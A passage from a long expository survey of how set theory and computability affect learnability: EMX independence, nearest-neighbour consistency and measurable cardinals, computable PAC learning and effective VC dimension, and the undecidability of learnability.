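We now choose a large finite number of points from that subset and make the positive examples uniform on them. For samples of 10 points, 180 points are enough for the sample to have no repeats at least three times out of four. There are two cases:

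- If the colour is 0, the learner returns a single point and misses nearly all the positive examples.
- If the colour is j, the learner always returns A with bⱼ. We let the true rule be A with the next marker, and give bⱼ half of the total probability. The learner then mislabels bⱼ, so its error is at least 1/2.

So for every sample size, some distribution on finitely many points makes the learner's error at least 1/2 with probability at least 3/4. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra credit the AI model GPT-6-Pro with suggesting the Erdős–Rado theorem for this half of the proof.

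If A is no larger than the set of real numbers, a deterministic learner exists. It assigns a different real number to each point of A and goes through a fixed list of the rational numbers until it finds one with enough of the sample on each side. It then chooses the marker whose index encodes both that rational number and how many sample points lie below it. The learner can choose a given marker only if exactly the right number of points falls below one particular cut. For a large sample, any exact count is unlikely, so the learner rarely chooses any given marker. (If nearly all the sample is one repeated point, the learner returns that point alone.)

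For the independence result, A has size aleph-omega. Under the generalized continuum hypothesis, the power set of any infinite set has the next larger size, so aleph-omega equals beth-omega and every deterministic learner fails. Some other models have more than aleph-omega real numbers, and in those a deterministic learner succeeds. A large continuum therefore makes this class learnable, although it makes the finite subsets of [0,1] unlearnable in EMX. The effects differ because a larger continuum enlarges the domain in EMX, while here the domain stays the same and the additional real numbers help the learner tell the domain's points apart.

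A deterministic learner must also, by definition, ignore the order of the sample. If the points are all different, their order is a uniformly random permutation, which the learner could otherwise use in place of coin flips.

Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra show that three combinatorial conditions characterize the classes a deterministic learner can learn on every domain smaller than aleph-omega. On every domain of size beth-omega or more, some class meets all three conditions but is unlearnable. ZFC therefore settles whether the characterization holds for countable domains, and the independent example requires a domain of a size that rarely appears in learning theory.

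### Nearest neighbours and measurable cardinals

The k-nearest-neighbour rule labels a new point by majority vote among the k closest points in the sample. In 1977, Charles Stone proved that this rule is universally consistent in ordinary finite-dimensional space if k grows without limit while k divided by the sample size shrinks to zero. Universal consistency means that, for every distribution, the error approaches the lowest that any rule can achieve. Unlike in PAC learning, the number of examples needed may depend on the distribution.

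The rule can be used in any metric space, which is a set with a suitable notion of distance. Most spaces in statistics are separable, which means that some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point, as the fractions do on the real line. In 2006, Frédéric Cérou and Arnaud Guyader showed by example that the rule can fail without separability. On [0,1], they set the distance between 0 and any other point to 1, and the distance between any two different nonzero points to 2. The point 0 has label 0 and probability 1/2. The other points have label 1, and the remaining probability is spread uniformly over them. The nearest neighbours of a new nonzero point are then all copies of 0, so the rule gives it the wrong label. The error approaches 1/2, although a perfect rule exists.

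Pestov (2020), in *A learning problem whose consistency is equivalent to the non-existence...*, points out a gap in this example. With these distances, every subset of [0,1] is measurable, so the distribution must give a probability to every subset. The usual uniform distribution does not, and whether it can be extended to do so is an old problem in measure theory.

The answer depends on real-valued measurable cardinals. An uncountable cardinal κ is real-valued measurable if a set of size κ has a probability measure that is defined on every subset, gives each single point probability zero, and gives probability zero to any union of fewer than κ sets of probability zero. Stanisław Ulam proved that the uniform distribution extends to all subsets of [0,1] exactly when there is such a cardinal no larger than the continuum. If there is none, every distribution on Cérou and Guyader's space is concentrated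 on countably many points, and the nearest-neighbour rule succeeds.

Pestov generalizes this from one space to a broad family of metric spaces. Every separable part of such a space must split into countably many pieces that are finite-dimensional in a certain sense. Ordinary finite-dimensional spaces and some infinite-dimensional ones satisfy this condition. The nearest-neighbour rule is universally consistent in every space of this family if and only if no real-valued measurable cardinal exists.

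For cardinals larger than the continuum, the proof again uses a colouring, this time of the pairs of points in a space of that size, where each pair's colour is the distance between its points. These cardinals have a strong Ramsey property, which gives an equally large subset in which all the distances are the same. The proof gives one point of this subset probability 2/3 and the label 1. It gives the other points the label 0 and spreads the remaining probability over them so that no single one of them has positive probability. A new point with label 0 is equally far from every point in the sample, so its k neighbours are a random selection. About two-thirds of them have the label 1, so the vote is wrong and the error approaches 1/3.

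For cardinals no larger than the continuum, Pestov shows that every learner, not only the nearest-neighbour rule, fails on some distribution. A learner can give at most one answer for each sample, and there are only as many samples as points in the space. This is too few answers to approximate all the essentially different sets that it would need to learn.

This does not show that the consistency of nearest neighbours is independent of ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that a real-valued measurable cardinal exists, so it cannot prove that the rule fails anywhere in this family. But ZFC might be able to prove that no such cardinal exists. Nobody can rule this out from the consistency of ZFC alone, although Pestov quotes the measure theorist David Fremlin as saying that "almost no-one is seriously searching" for such a proof.

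Hanneke, Kontorovich and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Bayes Consistency in Metric Spaces*, ask which metric spaces have a universally consistent learner. They call a space essentially separable if every probability distribution on it is concentrated on some separable part. Their algorithm, OptiNet, keeps a subset of the sample points that are at least a chosen distance apart. It relabels each kept point by a majority vote among the sample points that are closer to it than to any other kept point, and gives a new point the label of the nearest kept point. OptiNet chooses the distance by minimizing a bound on the error.

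Hanneke and colleagues prove that OptiNet is universally consistent in every essentially separable metric space and that no learner is universally consistent in any other. If no real-valued measurable cardinal exists, every metric space is essentially separable, so OptiNet works in all of them. If one exists, there are spaces where every learner fails. The nearest-neighbour rule fails for some distributions even on separable infinite-dimensional spaces.

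### When fitting the data is not enough

Set theory also affects ordinary PAC learning with labeled examples, through the measurability condition in the characterization theorem. The earlier example assumed the continuum hypothesis, and its rules were the countable initial segments of a reordered [0,1], together with the whole interval. A learner could fit every sample and still have error 1.

The usual proof fails here because it requires a large sample to estimate the probabilities of all the rules accurately at the same time. Every finite sample lies inside some initial segment, so that segment's observed frequency is 100%, but its probability under the uniform distribution is zero. As Pestov explains, the usual proof depends on Fubini's theorem, which lets one calculate a probability by averaging over the variables in either order. The theorem applies only to measurable events.

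Pestov addressed this in 2011 by changing the learner. The rules of the class are put in a well-order, meaning that every non-empty collection of rules has a first member, and the order is chosen to be as short as possible. The learner returns the first rule that fits the sample. It never goes past the true rule, so for any given true rule, its possible answers come from a collection smaller than the continuum. Under the continuum hypothesis this collection is countable, and the usual proof works for countable classes.

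Martin's Axiom allows the same argument when the collection is uncountable. Under one form of the axiom, a compact Hausdorff space cannot be a union of fewer than continuum-many nowhere dense sets if every family of disjoint open sets in the space is countable. Nowhere dense sets are too sparse to fill any open region, even approximately. The continuum hypothesis implies Martin's Axiom, but the axiom is also compatible with a larger continuum.

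Pestov (2011), in *PAC learnability under non-atomic measures*, notes that the proof essentially needs only one consequence of Martin's Axiom, that a union of fewer than continuum-many measurable sets is measurable. Such a union also has probability zero if each set does. ZFC proves both facts for countable unions. The stronger version extends the usual estimates from countable classes to all classes smaller than the continuum, without requiring more examples. Under Martin's Axiom, every class of finite VC dimension therefore has a PAC learner, provided that each rule is measurable. But the proof gives no way to construct the well-order, and other learners that fit the data may still fail.

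The same paper applies this method to distributions that give every single point probability zero. Some classes of infinite VC dimension are then learnable, such as the class of all finite sets and all sets that leave out only finitely many points. The learner only has to decide between the empty set and the whole domain, because any finite set of points has probability zero. Under Martin's Axiom, a class is learnable for these distributions exactly when a modified VC dimension is finite, one that counts how many uncountable sets, instead of single points, the rules can label in every possible way.

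In August 2026, Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues answered a question of Pestov's by constructing an example of the failure in ZFC alone (*A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One*). Their construction starts from κ, the smallest number of sets of length zero whose union does not have length zero. κ is at least aleph-1 and at most the continuum. Its value varies between models of ZFC, but the construction works in all of them.

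They build a chain of κ sets, each containing all the earlier ones. At each stage, the union of the earlier sets has length zero because there are fewer than κ of them, so it can be enlarged to a measurable set of length zero. The union Y of the whole chain does not have length zero. The class consists of the sets in the chain, the empty set and the whole interval, and its VC dimension is again 1.

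The learner returns the first set in the chain that contains all the positive examples. If there are no positive examples, it returns the empty set, and if any positive example lies outside Y, it returns the whole interval. Its output always fits the data. But if the true rule is the whole interval and all the sample points lie in Y, the learner returns a set of probability zero, so its error is 1.

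Campos and colleagues choose the distribution so that every measurable event that includes all such samples has probability 1, whatever the sample size. This is slightly weaker than failing with probability 1, because Y may not be measurable, and then the failure has no well-defined probability. It still violates the PAC guarantee, which they define to cover nonmeasurable events as well. Under Martin's Axiom, Pestov's theorem provides a different learner that succeeds on the same class.

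## Do the set-theoretic results reach learners that can be built?

The definitions of PAC and EMX learning require only that a suitable function from samples to answers exists. In the journal version of the EMX paper, Ben-David, Hrubeš and their coauthors attribute the independence result to requiring the existence of a learning function "rather than the existence of a learning algorithm" (quoted in Taylor).

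Taylor points out that working with functions simplifies proofs and lets theorists separate how much information a sample contains from how much computation it takes to use it. But a function can exist even if there is no way to compute it. The 17-example learner derived from the continuum hypothesis is no use in practice, because it relies on an order and lists that only the axiom of choice supplies.

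The *Learnability* posting, by Jacob Hilton, gives an informal reason to think that no realistic method could do better. If the unknown distribution is uniform on 3m random points in [0,1], a learner with m examples has seen at most m of these points and must name 2m of them. It can add any number of random guesses, but the probability that any of them hits an unseen point is zero.

### No measurable function solves EMX on the reals

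Hart replaces this intuition with a proof that covers every Borel measurable function. Borel sets are the sets we can build from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. A function is Borel measurable if, for every Borel set of outputs, the inputs that map into it also form a Borel set.

This includes every function a program could compute on real numbers. If a program reads its inputs digit by digit, each digit of its output depends on only finitely many input digits, so it computes a continuous function. An idealized program that compares exact real numbers in a single step can branch in only countably many ways, so it still computes a Borel function.

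A successful learner gives a monotone compression scheme from m + 1 points to m, for some m. Hart shows that if the learner is Borel measurable, the compressor can be too. The reconstructor's finite set must contain every sample that the compressor reduces to the same m points, so there can be only finitely many such samples. The compressor is therefore finite-to-one.

Take m = 2, and suppose first that the compressor is continuous. Say it drops 0.7 from the sample 0.2, 0.5, 0.7. If we move the three points very slightly, it must still drop the largest, because dropping a different one would make the kept pair jump. We can move these points gradually to any other three without letting two of them meet, so the compressor must drop the largest point of every sample. It therefore keeps 0.2 and 0.5 whenever the third point is larger than 0.5. Infinitely many samples fit that description, so a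 continuous compressor can't be finite-to-one.

A Borel function may jump, but it is continuous on a set that contains nearly all samples, in the sense that those left out form a countable union of nowhere dense sets. Around any sample in this set, the compressor drops the point in the same position from every nearby sample in the set. A theorem of Kuratowski and Ulam then gives a kept pair that forms a sample in the set with each of infinitely many third points, which is the same contradiction. Hart suggests that the paper's title should have been "EMX-learning is impossible".

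Pestov (2020) extends the proof to Lebesgue measurable functions, a larger class whose members may behave arbitrarily on a set of samples with volume zero. By Luzin's theorem, such a function is continuous on a compact set that contains all but an arbitrarily small part of the volume. The compressor always drops the point in the same position within some small region of that set that has positive volume. Fubini's theorem then gives a kept pair for which the possible third points have positive total length, so there are infinitely many.

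Neither proof depends on the size of the continuum. If we require the learner to be measurable, the class of finite subsets of [0,1] is not learnable in any model of ZFC, so the question is no longer independent. Without that requirement, the continuum hypothesis makes the class learnable, but only with functions that no program could compute.

These functions depend heavily on the axiom of choice. In 1970 Robert Solovay constructed a model of the other ZFC axioms, plus a weak form of choice, in which every set of real numbers is Lebesgue measurable. (The construction assumes that the existence of a certain very large infinite size is consistent with ZFC.) In that model, Pestov's argument applies to every function, so no EMX learner exists.

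Pestov concludes that the independence of EMX could be an artefact of allowing non-measurable learners, but leaves open whether some learning problem on an ordinary space, such as the real line, has a measurable solution only under axioms beyond ZFC. The nearest-neighbour theorem does not answer this question, because the spaces where the extra axioms matter are non-separable.

### Countable domains

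A computer never receives an arbitrary real number. If it stores each number in 64 bits, it can represent at most 2^64 values. The set of all these values is finite, so an EMX learner can return it without looking at any examples.

The problem is also solvable on an infinite domain that is countable. Hart notes that the advertising example doesn't need [0,1], since fractions could name the visitors equally well. A program can list the fractions between 0 and 1 in order of their denominators. The learner then returns every fraction up to the one in its sample that is furthest along the list, as it did with whole numbers. By the earlier calculation, 8 examples are enough to capture two-thirds of the probability at least two times out of three.

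This learner is a short program, and ZFC proves that it works, but it is not very useful because its answers can be very large. If the sample contains a fraction whose denominator is about a million, the answer contains roughly 300 billion fractions. EMX allows answers of any finite size.

Taylor suggests restricting learning theory in general to computable numbers, numbers whose digits some program can print. There are only countably many programs, so the domain is countable and a learner exists. But no program can list exactly the computable numbers, so this learner isn't a program either. Taylor therefore treats a countable domain and a computable learner as separate requirements, which one could combine. Both requirements would complicate the theory. For example, the least upper bound of a set of computable numbers may not be computable, so some standard proofs would have to use approximations.

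The 2026 result on learning from positive examples has similar limits. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra ask whether any learning rule exists, "even an uncomputable one". The finite strings that a computer could receive form a countable domain, and the paper's characterization of learnability holds in ZFC for countable domains.

### Supervised learning depends on finite parts

In ordinary supervised learning, the examples have labels and the learner may return any rule, including one outside the class. This kind of learning does not depend on the size of the continuum, even if the domain is uncountable and the learner can be any function.

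For two labels, Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017) derive this from the VC dimension. Since the VC dimension has finite character, two models of ZFC with the same domain and the same class, one model inside the other, agree on its value, and so on whether the class is PAC learnable. (They consider only distributions on countably many points, which avoids the measurability problem.)

*PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (Dughmi, 2025) describes a much more general result in the transductive model of learning. In this model, an adversary chooses n labeled points, and one label, picked uniformly at random, is hidden. The learner sees all the points and the other n − 1 labels, and must predict the missing one. Its error is its expected loss on the worst dataset the adversary could choose. In the "realizable" version, some rule in the class must fit the whole dataset. The sample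 complexity is the smallest n for which some learner has error at most ε.

For example, suppose the rules are upright rectangles in the plane, and points inside the rectangle have the label 1. The learner can draw the smallest rectangle around the visible points labeled 1 and predict 1 only inside it. It makes a mistake only if the hidden label belongs to one of the at most four points that determine the edges of the smallest rectangle around all the points labeled 1. Its error is at most 4/n, so 80 points are enough to keep the error to 5%. A learner that chooses an arbitrary rectangle fitting the visible labels can be wrong every time.

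The transductive model has no unknown distribution, but it is closely related to PAC learning. To fill in a missing label with a PAC learner, we train it on n random draws from the visible examples. If we drew from all n examples instead, the draws would miss the hidden one about 37% of the time, so leaving it out multiplies the error by at most about e. A transductive learner has low average error on random data, so we can turn it into a PAC learner by training it several times on fresh samples and using a few more examples to pick the best result. Dughmi shows that in the realizable case with bounded losses, the two models need nearly the same number of examples. In the agnostic case, the numbers may still differ by a factor of up to about 1/ε.

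Here, a property is compact if the finite parts of an object determine whether the object has it. For example, we can colour an infinite graph with k colours, so that neighbours differ, exactly when we can do this for each of its finite subgraphs. Dughmi, Asilis and others proved that transductive learning is compact for most natural losses. The finite parts of a learning problem are its restrictions to finitely many points, labels and rules, and the whole problem is learnable with a given sample complexity exactly when all of these parts are.

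For classification, the proof treats learning as a matching problem. It starts with n points and all the ways that rules in the class can label them. Hiding one label at a time turns each full labelling into n puzzles, where the learner must predict the hidden label. Different labellings can share a puzzle, and the learner's prediction is right for at most one of them. To have error at most ε, the learner must solve at least (1 − ε)n of the puzzles for every labelling.

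Philip Hall's marriage theorem determines when this is possible for finitely many labellings. Marshall Hall extended it to infinite collections of any size, provided each item needing matches has only finitely many candidates. Here each labelling has exactly n candidate puzzles, however many rules and labels there are. So if the learner can satisfy every finite collection of labellings, it can satisfy all the labellings at once.

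If a forcing extension adds new functions but leaves the domain, the labels and the class unchanged, the finite parts also stay the same. The sample complexity in the transductive model then can't change, so this kind of independence cannot arise. (One could still define a class as "every subset of [0,1] if the continuum hypothesis is false, and only the empty set if it is true". But this definition gives different classes in different models, whereas in EMX the class stays the same and its learnability changes.)

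The theorem does not apply to EMX because an EMX learner must be proper, meaning that its predictions must all come from a single member of the class. The matching argument does not guarantee this because it relies on solving each puzzle separately, which an improper learner can do. Dughmi notes that the finite parts of such a problem can be easy to learn even when the whole problem is unlearnable or its learnability is independent of ZFC.

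### Statements about integers and programs

Another argument applies to any learner that is a program, whether proper or improper. Consider the sentence "for every input x and every number of steps t, program p has not printed the word *yes* after running on x for t steps". The inputs are finite strings, which we can code as whole numbers, so the sentence quantifies only over whole numbers. For any given x and t, a finite calculation settles whether p has printed the word.

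A forcing extension of a model of ZFC contains new sets, perhaps including new real numbers, but no new whole numbers. The program therefore has the same inputs and the same runs in both models, so the sentence is true in both or false in both. Logicians call such a sentence absolute between the two models.

It follows that if ZFC alone doesn't decide the sentence, adding the continuum hypothesis doesn't decide it either. Suppose ZFC and the continuum hypothesis together proved the sentence. Every model of ZFC has a forcing extension in which the hypothesis is true, so the sentence would be true in that extension and therefore in the original model. The sentence would then be true in every model of ZFC, so ZFC alone would prove it. The same argument works for the negation of the hypothesis, because every model also has an extension in which the hypothesis is false.

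Many claims about learning have this form. Suppose the domain is the whole numbers, one program lists the rules in a class, and another program is the learner. We can then state the PAC guarantee using only whole numbers, by considering distributions that give rational probabilities to finitely many points. The guarantee for other distributions on the whole numbers follows by approximation. Even the claim that some program learns the class has this form, because programs are finite strings.

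In another posting in the *Learnability* thread, Joe Shipman claims more broadly that all known mathematically definable problems of practical significance have absolute formulations that do not depend on the continuum hypothesis. Shipman objects that each input in EMX contains infinite information, since a real number has infinitely many digits. A more realistic learner would receive the digits in a stream and output its answer as a stream too, and the independence proof would not seem to apply to it.

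An absolute sentence can still be unprovable in the way Gödel discovered. Forcing leaves the whole numbers unchanged, but other models of ZFC can contain additional, nonstandard whole numbers. The sentence about program p may be true in one such model and false in another.

### How much should the result worry anyone?

The EMX theorem concerns one learning problem that ZFC leaves open. In *Measuring AI's ability to learn is difficult* (2019), a press release about the EMX paper, the University of Waterloo announced that there can be no exact method for deciding whether machine learning can solve a given problem. The theorem does not show this, because a general method would have to handle a whole family of problems. No such method exists for classes described by programs, but this follows from Rice's theorem and does not involve the continuum.

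In their preprint, Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues acknowledge that their example may not arise in practical applications. They argue that it still reveals a weakness in the definition of learning, because whether a problem is learnable can depend on the model of set theory.

Taylor doubts that this weakness matters much. The proof uses only a well-order of the points in [0,1], not the interval's usual structure, so in Taylor's view the problem is about compressing ordinals, the numbers that mark positions in a well-order. The result may show only that the definition of learning technically covers a case that nobody normally cares about. Taylor does accept one broader consequence, that no dimension of the familiar kind can characterize every kind of learning.

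In *Unprovability comes to machine learning*, a commentary for *Nature*, Reyzin also allows that the result might have no practical importance. But Reyzin recommends introducing new models of learning carefully and re-examining the subtleties of established ones, and hopes that the result will bring the field "a healthy dose of humility". Later work supports this advice, since it found independence in bandit learning and in proper classification with many labels, both of which researchers studied long before EMX. Taylor's assessment still seems right for learners that can be built, because in the known examples that depend on the sizes of infinite sets, the domain is uncountable and the learner can be an arbitrary function.

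Taylor also warns that no reasonable definition is likely to remove independence altogether. One can take an ordinary learning problem and make its rules depend on whether a program halts, using a program whose halting ZFC cannot settle. The rules are then computable and the domain can be countable, yet ZFC may not determine whether the class is learnable. Taylor's version does not quite work as written, because it uses a step number that exists only in a nonstandard model, but Sterkenburg's argument from Rice's theorem leads to the same conclusion. Taylor admits that such examples feel illegitimate, and suspects that a definition strict enough to exclude all of them would be trivial.

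## What changes when the learner must be a program?

The independence of EMX depends on learners that no computer could run. In response, *On Learnability with Computable Learners* (Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) proposed computable PAC learning, in which the learner must be a program. Learnability then no longer depends on the size of the continuum, but finite VC dimension no longer guarantees it. Some classes of VC dimension 1 have no computable learner, however much time and data are allowed.

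A computable learner is a program that takes a finite sample and outputs another program, which labels new points. Both programs must halt on every input. The domain is the whole numbers, which can encode text, images or anything else a computer stores. Running time is unlimited, so the definition lies between ordinary PAC learning, where the learner can be any function, and Leslie Valiant's original 1984 version, where it must run in polynomial time.

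The difficulties come mostly from noisy labels. Call a class listable if a program can list programs for all its rules and no others. If some rule in a listable class fits every label, a learner can go through the list until it finds a rule that fits the sample, and finite VC dimension guarantees that this works. In the agnostic setting, there may be no rule that fits. The learner must still do nearly as well as the best rule, but it has no way to check whether a better rule comes later in the list, because the best rule's error is unknown.

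### Proper and improper learners

In ordinary PAC learning with two labels, requiring the learner to be proper, meaning that it must output a rule from the class, doesn't change which classes are learnable. This requirement can matter when the learner must be a program. *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* (Akbari and Harrison-Trainor, 2024) describes a simple class for which it does.

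A class of rules can be built from a numbered list of all programs. Whenever program e halts within s steps, the class contains a rule that labels the points 2e and 2s + 1 with 1 and every other point with 0. A program can list these rules by running all programs for more and more steps. Each rule labels only two points 1, so the VC dimension is at most 2.

Suppose this class had a proper computable learner, and let m be the number of examples it needs for ε = δ = 1/3. To find out whether program e halts, we give the learner m copies of the point 2e with the label 1. If e halts, some rule in the class labels 2e with 1, so the learner must return such a rule. If e never halts, every rule in the class labels 2e with 0, so the learner's rule does too. We could therefore solve the halting problem by running the learner and checking how its output labels 2e.

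An improper learner avoids this by working with a larger class, which contains every rule that labels exactly two points 1. It can find a rule in the larger class with the fewest errors on the sample by considering only the sample points and a couple of others. The larger class contains the best rule in the original class, so the learner does nearly as well as that rule without knowing which programs halt.

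### A class that no program can learn

In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues asked in *Open Problem* whether every class of finite VC dimension has a computable learner if the learner may be improper. Sterkenburg showed that some do not. *Find a witness or shatter* (Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2023) gives another such class, with a construction that is easier to follow.

The proof starts by turning any computable learner into a program that finds labellings no rule in the class produces. Suppose m examples are enough for the learner to come within 1/8 of the best rule's error with probability above 6/7. As we saw earlier, any 2m points have a labelling on which the learner's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. A program can find such a labelling by trying each one, running the learner on every possible sample of m examples and counting how often its error is at least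 1/8. No rule in the class produces this labelling, because if one did, the best rule's error would be zero and the learner would have to succeed with probability above 6/7.

If a class has a computable learner, then for some number n, a program can take any n points and name a labelling of them that no rule in the class produces. Delle Rose and colleagues construct a class for which, whatever n is, every program that attempts this fails on some set of n points.

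The construction gives every pair of a program and a number n its own block of n even numbers, then runs the program on that block. Suppose the block is 20, 22, 24, and the program halts after 500 steps with the answer 1, 0, 1. The class then contains a rule that matches this labelling by assigning 1 to 20 and 24. The rule also assigns 1 to one odd number that encodes the pair and the 500 steps, and it assigns 0 to everything else. If the program never halts on its block, or its answer isn't a labelling of the block, the class contains no rule for that block.

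Any program meant to name missing labellings therefore gives a wrong answer on its own block, so the class has no computable learner. But its VC dimension is only 1, because no two of its rules label the same point 1. To shatter two points, a class needs one rule that labels both points 1 and another that labels only the first point 1.

To find the rule for a block, a learner can run the block's program. If the program halts, the learner has the rule. While the program is still running, the learner has no general way to determine whether the class has a rule for that block, because of the halting problem. Ordinary PAC learning allows the learner to be any function, including one with this information built in, so the class is still PAC learnable in that sense. A program can check a proposed rule by running the block's program for the number of steps given by the odd number, so the class is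 decidable as well as listable.

Sterkenburg's class is even simpler to define. For each s, it has one rule, which labels x with 1 if program x halts within s steps when run on its own number. These rules form a chain, so the VC dimension is again 1. Suppose a program B could take any n points and output a labelling of them that no rule in the class produces. A standard theorem in computability lets us write n programs that have access to their own and each other's numbers. Each program runs B on those n numbers, halts if B labels its own number 1, and loops forever otherwise. When s is large enough for all the halting programs to finish, the rule for s produces exactly the labelling that B output, so no such B exists.

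### When a program can learn

Delle Rose and colleagues also prove the converse, that a class has a computable learner if, for some k, a program given any k + 1 points can name a labelling of them that the class can't produce. The smallest such k is the effective VC dimension. The ordinary VC dimension is the smallest k for which such a labelling always exists, whether or not a program can find it. Cutoffs assign the label 1 to every point below some number and 0 to the rest. Given any two points, a program can name the labelling that gives the lower one 0 and the higher one 1, so the effective VC dimension of cutoffs is 1, the same as the ordinary one. The class built from blocks has ordinary dimension 1 but infinite effective dimension.

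To build a learner from a program that names missing labellings, we again enlarge the class. We add every rule that labels only finitely many points 1 and that, on any k + 1 points below the last point it labels 1, avoids the labelling the program names for those points. The enlarged class has VC dimension at most k + 1. If the largest point in a sample is M, the learner only needs to consider added rules that label everything above M with 0. There are finitely many of these, and the learner can use the program to check each one. Changing any original rule to label everything above M with 0 gives one of them, with the same errors on the sample. The learner can therefore minimize the training error over the enlarged class.

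A class thus has a computable learner, possibly improper, exactly when its effective VC dimension is finite. The proof also gives every such class a computable learner with a computable sample size, because the number of examples that learner needs depends only on k and the target error.

This is not true of proper learners. Sterkenburg calls a class strongly learnable if it has a computable learner whose sample size has a computable upper bound, and shows that a class is strongly learnable by a proper learner exactly when its VC dimension is finite and some program minimizes the training error over the class.

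If such a minimizer exists, the usual theory shows that it learns, with a sample size that we can compute from the VC dimension. Conversely, suppose we have a proper learner with a computable sample size, and we want to minimize the error on a sample of n examples. We treat the sample as the unknown distribution, with probability 1/n for each example, and compute how many draws the learner needs to get an error less than 1/n above that of the best rule. We then run it on every possible sequence of that many draws and keep the output with the fewest errors on the sample. At least one output must be that close to the best rule. Since error rates on n examples are multiples of 1/n, the output we keep has the same error as the best rule.

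If a proper learner has a computable sample size, however fast it grows, it can be replaced by one whose sample size grows only polynomially as the target error shrinks. Sterkenburg left open whether a class could have a proper computable learner but no computable sample size, and Delle Rose and colleagues found such a class.

The class uses an undecidable set of numbers that a program can list, such as the numbers of the programs that halt. For each k there is a block of k points. The class contains every rule that assigns the label 1 to all but one point of a single block. If k is in the undecidable set, the class also contains a rule that assigns 1 to all of block k and to an extra point that records when the program lists k.

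Suppose every point of block k appears once in the sample, always with the label 1. A program that minimized the training error exactly could be used to decide whether k is in the undecidable set, so no such program exists. But a learner can come close with a rule that leaves out one point of the block. In any sample, some point of the block accounts for at most 1/k of the examples, so leaving it out adds at most 1/k to the training error. As the learner gets more examples, it runs the list for longer and finds more of the whole-block rules. Its extra error is then at most 1/k, where k is now the smallest number that has yet to appear in the list.

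This extra error shrinks to zero, because each small number that will ever appear does so eventually. The learner therefore succeeds in the limit. But no program can compute how long to wait for those numbers, so no program can take a target error and compute how many examples are sure to be enough. A similar problem arises with bounds for length generalization.

The four kinds of learnability compare as follows:

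| The learner | A class is learnable exactly when |
|---|---|
| Any function | its VC dimension is finite |
| A program, proper or improper | its effective VC dimension is finite |
| A proper program | its VC dimension is finite, and a program in the class's own rules gets within a margin of the lowest training error, where the margin shrinks to zero as the sample grows |
| A proper program with a computable sample size | its VC dimension is finite, and a program minimizes the training error exactly |

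Each condition is strictly stronger than the one above it, even for decidable classes.

### Do natural classes show the gap?

All these examples depend on an arbitrary choice of how to number the programs. Akbari and Harrison-Trainor ask whether the gap can also appear for a natural class, such as the half-planes, whose definition involves no such choice.

"Natural" can be made precise with oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions a program could not answer alone. A natural definition should give the same class for any two oracles that can compute each other. Half-planes whose boundaries are computable with the oracle pass this test. The class built from halting programs fails it because program 5, for example, may halt with one oracle and run forever with the other. We could ignore the oracle when defining the class, but a learner with a strong enough oracle could then determine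 which programs halt and learn the class.

Akbari and Harrison-Trainor prove that when programs have access to a sufficiently powerful oracle, every listable class that passes this test and has finite VC dimension has a proper computable learner with a computable sample size. For any sample, the lowest training error in the class can take only finitely many values. A theorem by Donald Martin implies that this value stops changing once the oracle is powerful enough, so one fixed table gives the lowest error for every sample. With an oracle that includes the table, the learner can search the list of rules until it finds one with that error.

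Real programs have no oracle, so to apply the theorem to them we have to assume that a natural statement about programs is true without an oracle whenever it is true with every sufficiently powerful one. This assumption is a well-established heuristic in computability theory, but not a theorem, and Akbari and Harrison-Trainor exclude natural problems that don't carry over easily to oracles. Their result is therefore good evidence, though not a proof, that the gap won't appear for the listable classes people want to learn.

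The theorem also needs some restriction on the class. Akbari and Harrison-Trainor construct a class whose rules no program can list. It is natural in their sense and has VC dimension 1, but it has no proper computable learner, even with a powerful oracle. They show that no such example exists for improper learners if one replaces the axiom of choice with the axiom of determinacy, which contradicts it.

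Finite classes have no gap, because a program can try every rule. A neural network with a fixed design and 32-bit weights can represent only finitely many rules, so a program can find one with the lowest possible training error. For a large network this search would take far too long, which makes the problem intractable but still computable.

### Online learning and continuous inputs

In online learning, an adversary presents points one at a time, and the learner predicts each label before seeing it. The Littlestone dimension of a class of rules is the smallest limit on mistakes that a learner can guarantee when all the labels fit a single rule in the class.

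The class built from blocks has Littlestone dimension 1, and a learner that must be a program can do as well on it as a learner that can be any function. The learner predicts 0 until it makes a mistake. The correct label at that point is 1, so the class must have a rule for that block. This means the block's program halts, and the learner can safely run it to find the rule. This method doesn't work for PAC learning with noisy labels, because a wrong label could make the learner wait forever for a program that never halts.

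More generally, Kalociński and Steifer (2025), in *Computable universal online learning*, report that every listable class of finite Littlestone dimension has a computable online learner with a fixed limit on its mistakes. For classes that are not listable, Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2024), in *Effective Littlestone Dimension*, tried the approach that had worked for the VC dimension, requiring a program that takes a tree of possible questions and names a sequence of answers that no rule in the class could produce. This condition is necessary for a computable learner that always halts and makes a limited number of mistakes, but it isn't sufficient. It becomes sufficient if the learner knows in advance how large the points can be.

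Kalociński and Steifer study a weaker goal, in which the learner must make only finitely many mistakes, with no bound fixed in advance. Under this goal, even some decidable classes are learnable but not by a program. The adversary only has to keep the labels so far consistent with some rule in the class, and it can keep switching rules. For example, if each rule labels a single point 1, the adversary can answer 0 forever, although no rule in the class labels every point 0. The labels may therefore follow a function that is a limit of rules in the class, and this function can be uncomputable even if every rule is computable. No program can then succeed, because once it stopped making mistakes, it could compute the function by using its own predictions as the labels.

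A program can't read a whole real number, so it has to handle continuous inputs through closer and closer approximations. In *On Computable Learning of Continuous Features*, Ackerman, Asilis and colleagues (2021) define computable PAC learning for such inputs. They construct a PAC-learnable class that has no proper computable learner with a computable sample size. They also give conditions under which a program can minimize the training error. In more general cases, they show that minimizing it is no harder than taking limits of convergent sequences, an operation as powerful as deciding whether programs halt.

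### Can a program decide whether a class is learnable?

So far, we have asked whether a program can learn a given class. We can also ask whether a program can determine from a class's description whether the class is learnable. Sterkenburg's argument from Rice's theorem, described earlier, shows that no program can do this for every class. Caro (2021), in *Undecidability of Learnability*, proves the same result by a direct reduction from the halting problem.

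Given a program M, Caro starts with all rules that assign the label 1 to only finitely many points, then changes each rule so that it labels point n with 0 if M halts within n steps. If M halts after exactly K steps, the rules can still label the points 0 to K − 1 in every possible way, but they all label every later point 0, so the VC dimension is K. If M never halts, the rules stay the same and the VC dimension is infinite.

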